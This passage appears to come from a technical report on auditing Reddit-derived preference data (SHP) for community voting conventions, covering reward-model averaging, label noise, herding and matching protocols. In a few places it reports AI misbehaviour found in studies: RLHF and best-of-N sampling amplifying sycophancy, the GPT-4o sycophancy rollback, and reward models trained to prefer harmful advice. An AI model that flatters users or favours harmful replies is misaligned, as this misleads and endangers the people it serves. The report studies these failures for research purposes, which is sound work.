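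Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar point about replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief and replies that correct it. Only mixed pairs, which have one reply of each kind, can create a gap between the two groups' average rewards. They also show that the win rate can be misleading, because the gap depends on the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), over the mixed pairs. Suppose a joke wins 60% of the time against each of nine serious replies but only 1% of the time against a tenth, excellent one. The joke wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its reward is about 0.09 below the serious replies' average.

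There is direct evidence that a small, concentrated set of labels can change a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, studied votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' replies. Voters there strongly disliked refusals, even when the request was toxic. The researchers took the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, swapped their labels and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. (In the same study, jokes raised a reply's chance of winning on Reddit.)

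### Can the model infer the community from the prompt?

Prompts from joke communities often look different from other prompts, although the joke example assumes they look the same. A title that starts with "Change my view that" identifies the subreddit, as does a photo caption asking for insults. A large enough model can learn to reward jokes after one kind of prompt and serious answers after another. It then fits both sets of votes, and the 54% average no longer describes what it has learned.

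*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an accidental case of this in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The harmlessness half consisted mostly of prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so models trained on both halves recognised the type of prompt and applied the matching standard. To study what happens when a model can't tell which standard applies, the researchers had to relabel half the dataset by the opposite standard.

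This escape works only for prompts that resemble the training data. Someone who asks an AI assistant how to get wine out of a carpet isn't posting on a joke forum or an advice forum. The training data contains no such prompts, so the training loss doesn't determine which convention the model will apply to them. Two models could fit the forum votes equally well and still rank answers to the carpet question differently.

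In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds. Within each set, accuracy on held-out pairs was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new replies, they chose different ones more than half the time on both preference tasks. High accuracy on held-out forum pairs therefore doesn't show which convention a model will apply elsewhere.

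A learned reversal can spread beyond its source. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned reward models on 1,000 pairs from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful advice labelled as better. Before this training, their Llama-based model never preferred the harmful advice in the test pairs. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields when trained on medicine, and in 97.3% when trained on finance. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, at 17% for the medical model and 37% for the financial one. It also varied widely by topic. The medical model chose the harmful reply in 69% of pairs about a husband and in none about historical figures.

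Puri and Prakash's experiment shows how far a reversal can spread when the training data has no correctly labelled pairs to counter it. A forum dataset should be less vulnerable, because it also contains correctly labelled pairs from other communities.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar leak in a language model. A reward meant for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. Even if a reward model keeps local conventions separate, a language model trained with it may still mix them.

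### Hidden context and Borda count

When the prompt doesn't reveal the community, the community is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects the label but isn't part of the model's input. They proved that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the probability that it beats a reply drawn at random from the full set, counting a comparison against itself as one half.

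This ranking can differ from what voters value on average. In a numerical case from their proof, recast here as three replies, voters value them as follows:

| Reply | Value to voters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of voters, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of voters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Reply A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, while B beats C in 90%. A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival, but the reward model ranks B first because B beats C so often. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, instead of the 60% in the data. A single reward per reply cannot fit all three win rates.

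By the same theorem, reversing every label with the same probability e doesn't change the ranking of replies if e is below one half. A Borda count of b becomes e + (1 − 2e)b, which still increases with b.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward function that can take any values, and pairs drawn uniformly from all possible ones. SHP, however, compares replies only within a thread and keeps only pairs that meet its rules on timing and minimum scores. Each thread belongs to one subreddit, so two communities never judge the same pair, and their conventions mix only because the model treats similar prompts alike. The Borda count is therefore best used here as a guide to how the model averages over kinds of reply, since it won't give exact rewards.

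More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose half the voters gain 3 from reply B compared with A and the other half lose 1. Now suppose half gain 1 and half lose 3. The votes split evenly in both cases, although B is better on average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. A developer needs other information, and in forum data the community's name is an obvious candidate.

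In an experiment on the relabelled data, a model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply for 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on harmlessness labels did so for 3.7%. Training on both sets of labels produced a compromise that matched neither standard, with the model preferring the harmful reply for 25.1% of the prompts and judging helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, against 72.6% for the helpfulness-only model.

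Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that give each reply a range of possible rewards. In one version, differences between replies accounted for 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A similar drop after pooling several subreddits would suggest that their conventions conflict.

### When a model can ignore the noise

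Researchers who study label noise use finer categories than random and systematic. *Label Noise* (2024) calls random noise symmetric, and separates noise that depends only on the true label from noise that also depends on the example's content. It uses "immunity" for cases where a learner can ignore the noise and still get the right answer with enough data. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) gives the usual definition of group-dependent noise, in which the chance of a given label, for the same content and true label, changes with the group. A voting convention fits this definition, with the community as the group.

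A model that only has to predict the winner of each pair can tolerate label noise if most labels for each kind of pair are right. This is the case when the communities' average error rate, weighted by each community's share of those pairs, is below one half. A flexible enough model will then learn the right winner. One community can reverse every label without changing this result if others supply enough pairs of the same kind.

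If the average error rate is above one half, the model will also be wrong about communities whose labels are accurate. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives an example with two groups. For one type of input whose true label is negative, group A has 25 examples, all labelled correctly, and group B has 100, of which 70 are wrongly labelled positive. Pooling them gives 70 positive labels and 55 negative ones, so a single classifier will wrongly predict positive for both groups, even though group A's labels contain no errors.

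According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), classifiers tolerate uniform noise up to a tipping point and then deteriorate quickly. Errors that depend on content can do serious damage at much lower rates, especially when they affect examples far from the true boundary between classes. On a forum, such an error would occur when voters choose a joke over a reply that is obviously more helpful.

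The one-half rule isn't enough for a reward model, because a reward model has to give each reply a single number. In the three-reply example, the error rates are 40%, 40% and 10%, so most labels for every pair favor the reply with the higher average value, but the model still ranks B above A. The noise is safe to ignore when error rates are below one half and similar across kinds of comparison. Preference data rarely meets the second condition exactly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people typically disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. One response is to use noise-robust losses, which change how training treats suspect labels.

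### How optimisation amplifies a small error

Whether a reward difference of 0.16 in favour of jokes is negligible depends on how hard the developer optimises the language model against the reward.

In reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original language model, the optimal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards for jokes have the same spread as rewards for serious replies but are higher by g, the odds of a joke are multiplied by e^(βg). If jokes originally make up 5% of replies and g is 0.16, they rise to 21% with β at 10 and to 56% with β at 20. If the reward model had learned the other communities' preference for serious replies, jokes would almost disappear.

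For best-of-N sampling, the overlap between the rewards for jokes and for serious replies matters more. If every joke scores even slightly above every serious reply, the system outputs a joke whenever at least one of the N samples is a joke. When 5% of samples are jokes, the chance of this is 1 − 0.95^N, or 56% with 16 samples and 96% with 64. If the rewards overlap heavily, the effect is small. With normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and the same gap of 0.16, best-of-16 raises the share of jokes only from 5% to about 6.5%.

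When N is large, the result of best-of-N sampling depends mainly on the upper tail of the rewards. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains the method's results by comparing the upper tails for correct and incorrect answers. More samples can make results worse if the rewards for incorrect answers vary widely. By the same reasoning, a reward model could prefer serious replies on average and still select mostly jokes at large N if a few jokes get extremely high rewards.

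Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common as N grew, and on the others it made agreement less common. Their formulas also show that neither method can introduce a behavior, such as writing jokes, that the original model never produces.

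More preference data normally allows more optimisation, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures optimisation by KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original's. In the paper's theory, the divergence a dataset can support grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units. The paper's experiments fit this closely, even with noisy labels. However, that noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, under which the better reply is always more likely to win. A reversed convention violates this assumption, so extra pairs from the same forum would not justify the extra optimisation.

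In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together with other changes, this reward weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A developer who suspects that a dataset rewards jokes should therefore count the jokes in the language model's output before and after optimisation.

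## Ruling out timing, herding and moderation

A subreddit's scores can suggest an unusual voting convention even when its members vote much as people do elsewhere. If jokes tend to be posted early, more people see them, and an auditor may conclude that the community prefers jokes. Herding, hostile outsiders, moderators and Reddit's own treatment of vote counts can also mislead an auditor. All of these factors vary between communities, so an auditor needs to check them before attributing the scores to a convention.

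### Posting time and visibility

Early replies have more potential voters, and those that gain a few votes move up the page, where still more readers see them.

Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, measured how much position matters on Hacker News, a technology site where users vote on links. He selected articles that entered the main ranking within 30 minutes of submission with exactly three upvotes. Their starting page then depended mostly on what else was in the ranking. Articles that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

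Timing also matters for replies. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) tried to predict which of ten consecutive comments in a Reddit thread would score highest. Using only timing and thread structure, their model was right 22–31% of the time, depending on the subreddit, against 15–19% for random guessing. Adding text features improved the result in four subreddits and worsened it in two.

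Early replies don't score higher in every forum. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017) compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments in 11 subreddits. Later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/news and r/4chan, and lower in the other seven. One explanation they suggest is that r/AskReddit threads can stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more, which brings new readers in bursts. Their comparison seems to pool comments from different threads, so late comments may look successful partly because busy threads last longer.

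The simplest control is to compare replies to the same post that appeared close together in time. For DialogRPT, Gao and colleagues allowed a gap of at most one hour. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) paired image posts and set the limit by how busy each subreddit was, from 30 seconds in r/pics to two hours in r/FoodPorn. Hessel and colleagues rejected dividing each score by the average for that hour because an hour was too coarse and one very popular post could make everything posted around it look bad. In r/aww, for example, posts from 6 a.m. averaged about 64 points and posts from 7 a.m. about 93.

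### Herding

Most voters can see a reply's current score, and it influences them. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this with a randomised experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, according to MIT News, they gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or, in the control group, no vote. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than a control comment, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. The downvotes had no lasting effect overall. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users corrected them while others followed them, and the two effects cancelled out.

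A passage quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports herding for politics, business, and culture and society, but no detectable herding for economics, IT, fun or general news. Two communities whose members value the same things could therefore have quite different gaps between scores. The site didn't sort comments by popularity, so these results don't include the extra visibility that an upvote brings on Reddit.

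Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. A program picked new posts and comments, gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote at random, and recorded the score four days later. After subtracting the experimental vote, they found these changes in the average score:

| | Extra upvote | Extra downvote |
|---|---|---|
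| 93,019 posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| 96,486 comments | No significant change | −37.4% |

The comment result matters more for preference pairs but is the less reliable of the two. Each treatment was supposed to be equally likely, yet 35,704 comments got an upvote, 31,830 got a downvote and 28,952 got no vote. Chance would almost never produce groups that unequal, so either the assignment wasn't even or the program lost more comments from some groups than from others. (The paper's introduction gives a total of 128,316 comments, the sum you get if you count the downvoted group twice.) The averages also depend heavily on a few very successful comments, since most comments in the experiment never received any other votes.

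Results differed by subreddit. An extra upvote significantly raised the scores of posts in r/AdviceAnimals, r/AskReddit and r/videos, and a downvote lowered them in r/AskReddit and r/pics. Among the 500 subreddits with the most posts in the sample, upvotes had a significant effect in 22%, downvotes in 21.6%, and both in 5.4%. The number of submissions a subreddit received explained almost none of this variation. In the nine subreddits where Glenski and Weninger studied comments, a downvote usually lowered the final score and an upvote rarely raised it.

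Herding amplifies the first few votes. If the early voters are typical of the community, herding adds random errors and widens score gaps without favouring any type of reply. If they aren't, for example because people who read new threads especially like jokes, herding can bias the final scores toward their preferences.

Herding also means that 400 upvotes are not 400 independent opinions. Stoddard describes an earlier experiment, MusicLab, that offered the same unknown songs on eight separate copies of a website, each ranking them by its own download counts. The best songs rarely did badly, but many others were popular in one copy and ignored in another. A Reddit thread is like a single copy of that site, so a joke that wins by 400 points in one thread is weaker evidence of a convention than jokes that win by 10 points in each of 40 threads.

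*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested how well Reddit scores still reflect what people like. Players saw pairs of images from eight subreddits, without their scores, and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of the 400 pairs. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs, and in nearly 90% of pairs where one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half. Agreement was lower in larger subreddits, but eight subreddits are too few to be confident in that pattern.

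That 68% is close to the 35 in 50 (70%) suggested earlier as a normal result when two readers check a community's votes. The figure is only a rough guide because images are easier to judge than advice, but a community where readers disagree with a third of the labels may have no special convention.

### Votes from hostile communities

Members of one community sometimes enter another community's thread to vote against it, which Reddit users call brigading. People interviewed for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a study of gun discussions on Reddit, commonly named brigading as a major problem.

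The best large-scale evidence concerns comments, because outsiders' votes are anonymous. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018), in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, examined 137,113 links from a post in one subreddit to a post in another. They compared each linked thread with an unlinked thread that started in the same subreddit at about the same time. After the link appeared, comments by members of the linking community rose 8.8-fold on average in the linked threads and 1.6-fold in the comparison threads. 1.3% of the links (1,809) were both hostile in tone and followed by an unusual influx, and fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of these conflicts. Many more people may have followed the links and voted without commenting.

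Local voters can also be hostile to visitors. In *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit*, Datta and Adar (2019) looked for people whose comments mostly did well in one subreddit and badly in another. They found 23,409 in the 2016 data, about 2% of the most active commenters. Some may have behaved worse in the second subreddit, while others may have been downvoted because voters there disagreed with them.

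In a dataset like SHP, a hostile group that downvotes a reply may push it below the minimum score and so remove it from the data. A group that upvotes a dissenting reply can reverse a label. Since such attacks affect particular threads, an auditor can leave out the threads that contribute most to a pattern and see whether it persists. A real convention should appear in most threads and in quiet periods. If a wider archive of Reddit is available, the auditor can also search it for hostile links to those threads.

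### Removed replies

When moderators remove a reply, the reply and its votes usually disappear from the data. This can change a community's apparent preferences even if nobody votes differently.

Suppose 20 of every 100 jokes come with a useful answer and win 60% of their comparisons with serious replies, while the other 80 are only jokes and win 20%. Overall, jokes win 28% of comparisons. If moderators remove the 80, the remaining jokes win 60%, and the community seems to prefer jokes even though its moderators remove most of them.

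Forums with stricter moderation don't necessarily vote differently. Horne and colleagues found that high-scoring comments had many of the same features in r/worldnews, which had strict rules, and r/worldpolitics, which had almost none. The rules in r/news were much like those in r/worldnews, but its voters favoured less analytic comments. This study, too, presumably lacked comments that moderators had already removed.

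SHP's minimum score of 2 also excludes many replies. In the six subreddits that Jaech and colleagues studied, slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point and another 5% scored lower, so a minimum of 2 would have excluded all of them.

No calculation can recover the replies that moderators removed. But the record of each community's rules shows which kinds of reply moderators remove, and an auditor should mark the community's preference about those kinds as unknown. Comparisons between two communities should use only the kinds of reply that both allow.

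### Approximate scores

Reddit deliberately obscures its vote counts to make manipulation harder. Until June 2014 it showed upvotes and downvotes separately but altered both by the same amount, so the difference between them was correct. It then stopped showing the two counts. Glenski and Weninger describe the newer scores as only "semi-accurate", although Reddit's administrators said that items still appeared in the right order. SHP uses scores collected long after this change, even for older threads.

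For posts, the score and the percentage of upvotes together give an estimate of the original counts. If s is upvotes minus downvotes and t is the share of votes that were upvotes, then

total votes = s / (2t − 1)

A post with s = 80 and t = 0.9 has about 100 votes, 90 of them upvotes. The estimated vote count becomes unreliable when t is near one half. With the same s, a t of 0.52 implies 2,000 votes and a t of 0.51 implies 4,000. SHP has no upvote ratio for replies.

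Approximate scores matter most when two replies are nearly tied. The Stanford team suggests using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other, but this still admits a pair with scores of 4 and 2. Hessel and colleagues required both a ratio of two and a difference of at least 20 points. A 20-point minimum is probably too strict for small advice forums, but requiring both a ratio and a minimum difference is sensible.

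### What SHP's timestamp rule leaves out

SHP includes only pairs in which the later reply has the higher score, so a winner can't owe its lead to being posted first. This rule assumes that early comments do better, which seems right for r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, the two SHP communities that Horne and colleagues studied. The assumption is untested for the other 16. If later replies have the advantage in some of them, the rule selects the pairs that timing has distorted.

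Posting time is also a poor measure of how many people saw a reply. Reddit's default "best" order depends on votes, and it showed only the top 200 comments when Glenski and Weninger wrote. A reply posted three hours after another may overtake it with a few lucky upvotes, then stay above it while most of the thread's readers arrive. The Stanford team acknowledges that the rule doesn't remove herding either.

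A more serious problem for an audit is that the later reply wins every pair in the dataset. Any feature that is more common in later replies will therefore seem popular. Consider 1,000 invented pairs of one joke and one serious reply. Voters don't care which is which, but the earlier reply wins 65% of the time, and jokes come first in 600 pairs because they are quicker to write:

| | Pairs | Joke wins | Pairs that SHP would keep |
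|---|---|---|---|
| Joke came first | 600 | 390 (65%) | 210, all won by the serious reply |
| Joke came second | 400 | 140 (35%) | 140, all won by the joke |

In the 350 pairs that remain, jokes win only 40% of the time, so the community seems to dislike them. Using all the pairs and averaging the two win rates, 65% and 35%, gives the correct answer of 50%. Reply length can mislead in the same way. Gao and colleagues found a weak correlation between length and votes, and people who reply late may write more because they can respond to earlier replies. If so, SHP exaggerates how much voters like long replies.

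The rule can also exclude a community's favourite answer. If four replies score 100, 40, 60 and 5, in order of posting, only one of the six possible pairs has a later winner, 60 over 40. The reply with 100 points doesn't appear in the dataset. SHP therefore over-selects late replies that overtook earlier ones, and it has few examples of a good first answer that stayed on top.

An auditor can partly repair this. SHP gives each reply an ID, a score and a posting time, so the auditor can list every reply that appears in a thread and form the missing pairs among them, including those that the earlier reply won. Replies like the first and last in the example are still missing, so pairs won by the earlier reply will remain too rare. Averaging the two orders, as in the table, reduces the effect of this on a comparison between jokes and serious replies.

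### A matching protocol

1. Rebuild the pairs within each thread, in both orders, and drop those with nearly tied scores.
2. Keep pairs posted within an hour of each other. Repeat with a shorter limit, such as 15 minutes, if enough pairs remain.
3. Keep pairs in which the longer reply is at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter one. Run the analysis without this step too, because it would hide a genuine preference for short or long replies.
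4. Calculate the win rate separately for pairs where the reply with the feature of interest came first and where it came second, and average the two.
5. Give each post the same total weight, or take at most five pairs from it. To estimate the uncertainty, draw whole posts at random with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this 1,000 times.
6. Compare communities only after these steps, using the same mix of time gaps in each. If one community's pairs are mostly minutes apart and another's mostly an hour apart, calculate win rates for short and long gaps separately and give them the same weights in both.

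Step 5 alone can change the conclusion. With m pairs per post and a correlation of ρ between results from the same post, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the pairs were independent. With 25 pairs from each of 40 posts and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 5.8. The 1,000 pairs then give the same precision as about 172 independent ones, and the standard error of a win rate near 50% rises from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

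A difference between two communities that disappears after matching was probably due to timing or length. A difference that remains may reflect a voting convention, but it could still come from herding or moderation, which matching doesn't remove.

### What the missing votes would reveal

Repeated snapshots of a thread would help to separate quality from visibility. Stoddard recorded scores on Reddit and Hacker News every ten minutes for about two weeks and modelled the number of votes an article would get in each interval:

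expected votes = e^(position effect + article quality)

He then added a term for the article's age and, to capture herding, a term for its current score. When he tested a similar model on the MusicLab data, its estimates closely matched the songs' relative popularity in a version of the site with random order and no download counts. On r/news and r/pics, however, the model with the score term implied that articles in positions 200 to 300 got more views than those in the top 50, so he removed the term for those subreddits. Even with snapshots, it can be hard to tell whether people voted for something because it had a high score or because it was near the top of the page.

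SHP has only one score per reply. Without individual votes and their times, nobody can tell whether the same people judged both replies in a pair, whether those people belonged to the community, or what score they saw when they voted. It is also impossible to count the readers who saw a reply and didn't vote. Reddit may hold some of this information, but even a complete voting record couldn't show what readers would have thought of a reply that moderators removed before anyone saw it.

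## Finding which features the votes reward

Matching can test whether a community rewards jokes, but only if someone thinks to check for them. Voters may also reward qualities that no rule mentions, such as sounding certain. Movva and colleagues built a method that finds such qualities without anyone having to name them in advance. It identifies how the two replies in a pair tend to differ, then measures how each difference relates to winning.

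### From pairs of replies to named features

An embedding model turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtract reply B's list from reply A's. The result reflects how the replies differ, but a person couldn't say what any single number in it means.

**Finding features.** A sparse autoencoder breaks this difference into parts that a person can name. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features:

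e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Here e is the embedding, each d is a feature's direction, learned from the whole dataset, and each z is that feature's strength in one pair. Training makes the rebuilt difference as accurate as possible while letting only about four of the 32 strengths differ from zero. Under that limit, the network can rebuild the differences accurately only if each direction captures a difference that recurs in many pairs. If A is a joke and B is a careful recipe, the pair might get +1.2 on a joke feature, −0.8 on a feature for exact measurements, and zero on most others. The sign shows which reply has more of the feature.

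To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high strengths and describes what sets reply A apart. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which reply fits each description better. The researchers keep the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's strengths, and they drop the feature if the correlation isn't significant. In the Reddit data, they kept 25 of the 32 features.

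**Regression.** The last step relates each feature to the labels:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The coefficient β measures the feature's effect, and ℓ is the difference in word count. Without ℓ, β for a feature found mostly in long replies would also include the effect of voters' preference for length. To make the effects easier to interpret, the researchers also report a change in win rate: A's predicted win rate when A has the feature minus A's predicted win rate when B has it. They assign replies to positions A and B at random, so a change of 10 points means the reply with the feature wins about 55% of the time, not 60%.

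### What the method found on Reddit

The Reddit pairs come from SHP-2. Movva and colleagues kept pairs in which the winner had a score of at least 10 and at least twice the loser's. They took no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. These are some of the 25 features:

| The reply … | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | +29 | 20% |
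| offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |
| gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |
| makes a curt, dismissive quip | −3 | 10% |
| gives a detailed, multi-sentence explanation | −10 | 30% |
| is brief and lacks substance | −12 | 8% |

The preference for direct advice suits a developer who wants helpful replies better than the preference for encouragement over guidance does. The preference for encouragement matches Lu's finding that encouraging comments on advice forums get higher scores.

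The preference for unqualified answers could teach a reward model to favour confidence even where doubt is justified. This preference probably isn't a forum convention, though, because HH-RLHF annotators showed a similar one. In that dataset, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower.

The joke effect is weak and was probably not statistically significant. A reply that jokes instead of giving advice wins about 51.5% of the time, and 15 of the other 24 features have larger effects. Only 12 of the 25 features passed the researchers' significance threshold (p below 0.002). An effect this small would need roughly 10,600 independent pairs with the feature to pass, or about 96,000 pairs in total. The cap of 1,000 pairs per subreddit would allow 129,000 only if every domain in SHP-2 were a subreddit with enough qualifying pairs.

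The descriptions also need checking against the replies. A "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gains 29 points while "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" lose 10, which makes no sense if both descriptions are accurate. Each description reduces a direction in a 1,536-dimensional space to a few words. The researchers treat descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs across the whole range of a feature's strengths. Twenty pairs per feature would probably be enough to catch a misleading description.

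The features also leave out much of what voters respond to. On Reddit, they predicted votes with an AUC of 0.717, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.833, so the features account for about 65% of its improvement over guessing. A convention could affect the remaining third without appearing in the list of features.

### The same features in other datasets

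The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the features can't be compared directly across datasets. To compare the datasets, they chose 12 general descriptions and took 10,000 random pairs of replies from each dataset. GPT-5 mini marked which reply in each pair fitted each description better, and the researchers then ran the same regression on these marks.

Replies with flippant jokes in place of substantive advice won more often on Reddit and LMArena but less often on HH-RLHF. Reddit users also favoured replies that took a critical stance and stressed bad consequences, while the annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset of chatbot conversations about values, disliked such replies. If a tenth of the pairs contain a joke, as on Reddit, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the test can detect a strong preference but not one of 3 points.

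These reversals may not be due to the voters alone, because people wrote the Reddit replies and language models wrote the replies in HH-RLHF. A commenter's joke about a thread may be funnier than a joke from an early chatbot. Comparisons between subreddits avoid this problem, since people wrote the replies on both sides.

### What the regression leaves open

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from all their datasets, because correctness might determine those labels and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. (Their appendix describes one filter as removing subjective pairs, presumably by mistake.) The results are therefore weak evidence of how people vote on r/askengineers or r/askscience when one answer is right and another is wrong. In particular, the 8-point preference for unqualified answers doesn't show that voters prefer a confident wrong answer to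 a cautious correct one.

The effects are also correlations, as the researchers note. Correlations are enough to predict what a reward model will learn, since the model will use anything that predicts the label, but they don't show that a community's members value jokes.

Posting time is the most serious alternative explanation, because the timestamp rule in SHP and SHP-2 makes features that are common in late replies look popular. Adding posting order to the regression wouldn't fix this, because order predicts every label perfectly and leaves nothing for the other features to explain. An auditor can add order and time gap as controls only after rebuilding the pairs in both orders, as in the matching protocol.

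### Does the language itself win votes?

Goyal and colleagues tried to get closer to measuring cause and effect in their study of Reddit posts. For each post in the top quarter of its subreddit for the month, they drew three posts from the same subreddit and day that had scored in the bottom half. They estimated each post's chance of success without using its text, from facts such as the author's earlier scores, removals and account age, and grouped posts with similar chances. Their regression compares posts within these groups and also controls for the day and hour.

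The results are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature. One post in four in the initial sample is a success, so the odds ratios can be turned into chances:

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | Chance of a high score, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Invites broad discussion | 1.43 | 32% |
| Readability | 1.40 | 32% |
| Adverbs | 1.05 | 26% |
| General informality | 0.98 | 25% |
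| Hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.97 | 24% |
| Toxicity | 0.95 | 24% |
| Conjunctions | 0.92 | 23% |
| Share of sentences that are questions | 0.71 | 19% |

The penalty for hedging is tiny, but it is consistent with the preference for unqualified replies in SHP-2. The results for informality conflict, with a slight penalty in posts and a 7-point gain in replies. Readers may want more care from someone who starts a thread than from someone who answers. The measures also differ, because the one for posts excludes specific kinds of informality, such as words of agreement, that have their own terms in the model.

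These estimates are causal only if the differences in language that remain after the controls are unrelated to anything else that affects votes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption. It could easily fail for questions. A post about a rare printer fault contains several questions and interests few people, and the study's broad topic categories would do little to separate the effect of the questions from that of the narrow topic. The direction of the larger effects is more believable than their exact size. When the researchers split their data into two periods and estimated the effects in each, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.76.

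The study also estimates a single effect for each feature across all 100 subreddits. Its controls allow success rates to differ between subreddits, but not the effects of the features. It did use an interaction term to let effects differ between newcomers and established users. One standard deviation of extra readability multiplied the odds of a high score by 1.65 for accounts less than 90 days old, compared with 1.40 for older ones. An auditor can also use an interaction term to compare subreddits.

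### A separate effect for each subreddit

An average over Reddit can hide strong local preferences. The 51.5% win rate for jokes would arise if jokes won 65% of the time in a quarter of subreddits and 47% in the rest. To look for such differences, an auditor can give every subreddit its own effect:

P(A wins) = σ(α + (β + δₛ)z + γₛℓ)

Here β is the feature's average effect, δₛ is subreddit s's departure from that average, and β + δₛ is the effect in that subreddit. The departures must sum to zero, or the model couldn't separate them from β. Movva and colleagues used this form to compare groups of annotators. They found, for example, that annotators' dislike of replies stressing sustainability varied with their politics. The formula above also gives each subreddit its own length effect, γₛ. If one community likes short replies and jokes are usually short, a shared length effect would make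 that community seem fonder of jokes than it is.

Take two invented subreddits, each with 1,000 pairs in which exactly one reply is a joke. Let z be +1 if the joke is reply A and −1 if it is reply B, and ignore length:

| | Joke wins | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking subreddit | 35% | −0.62 |
| Fiction subreddit | 60% | +0.41 |
| Both, with one shared effect | 47.5% | −0.10 |

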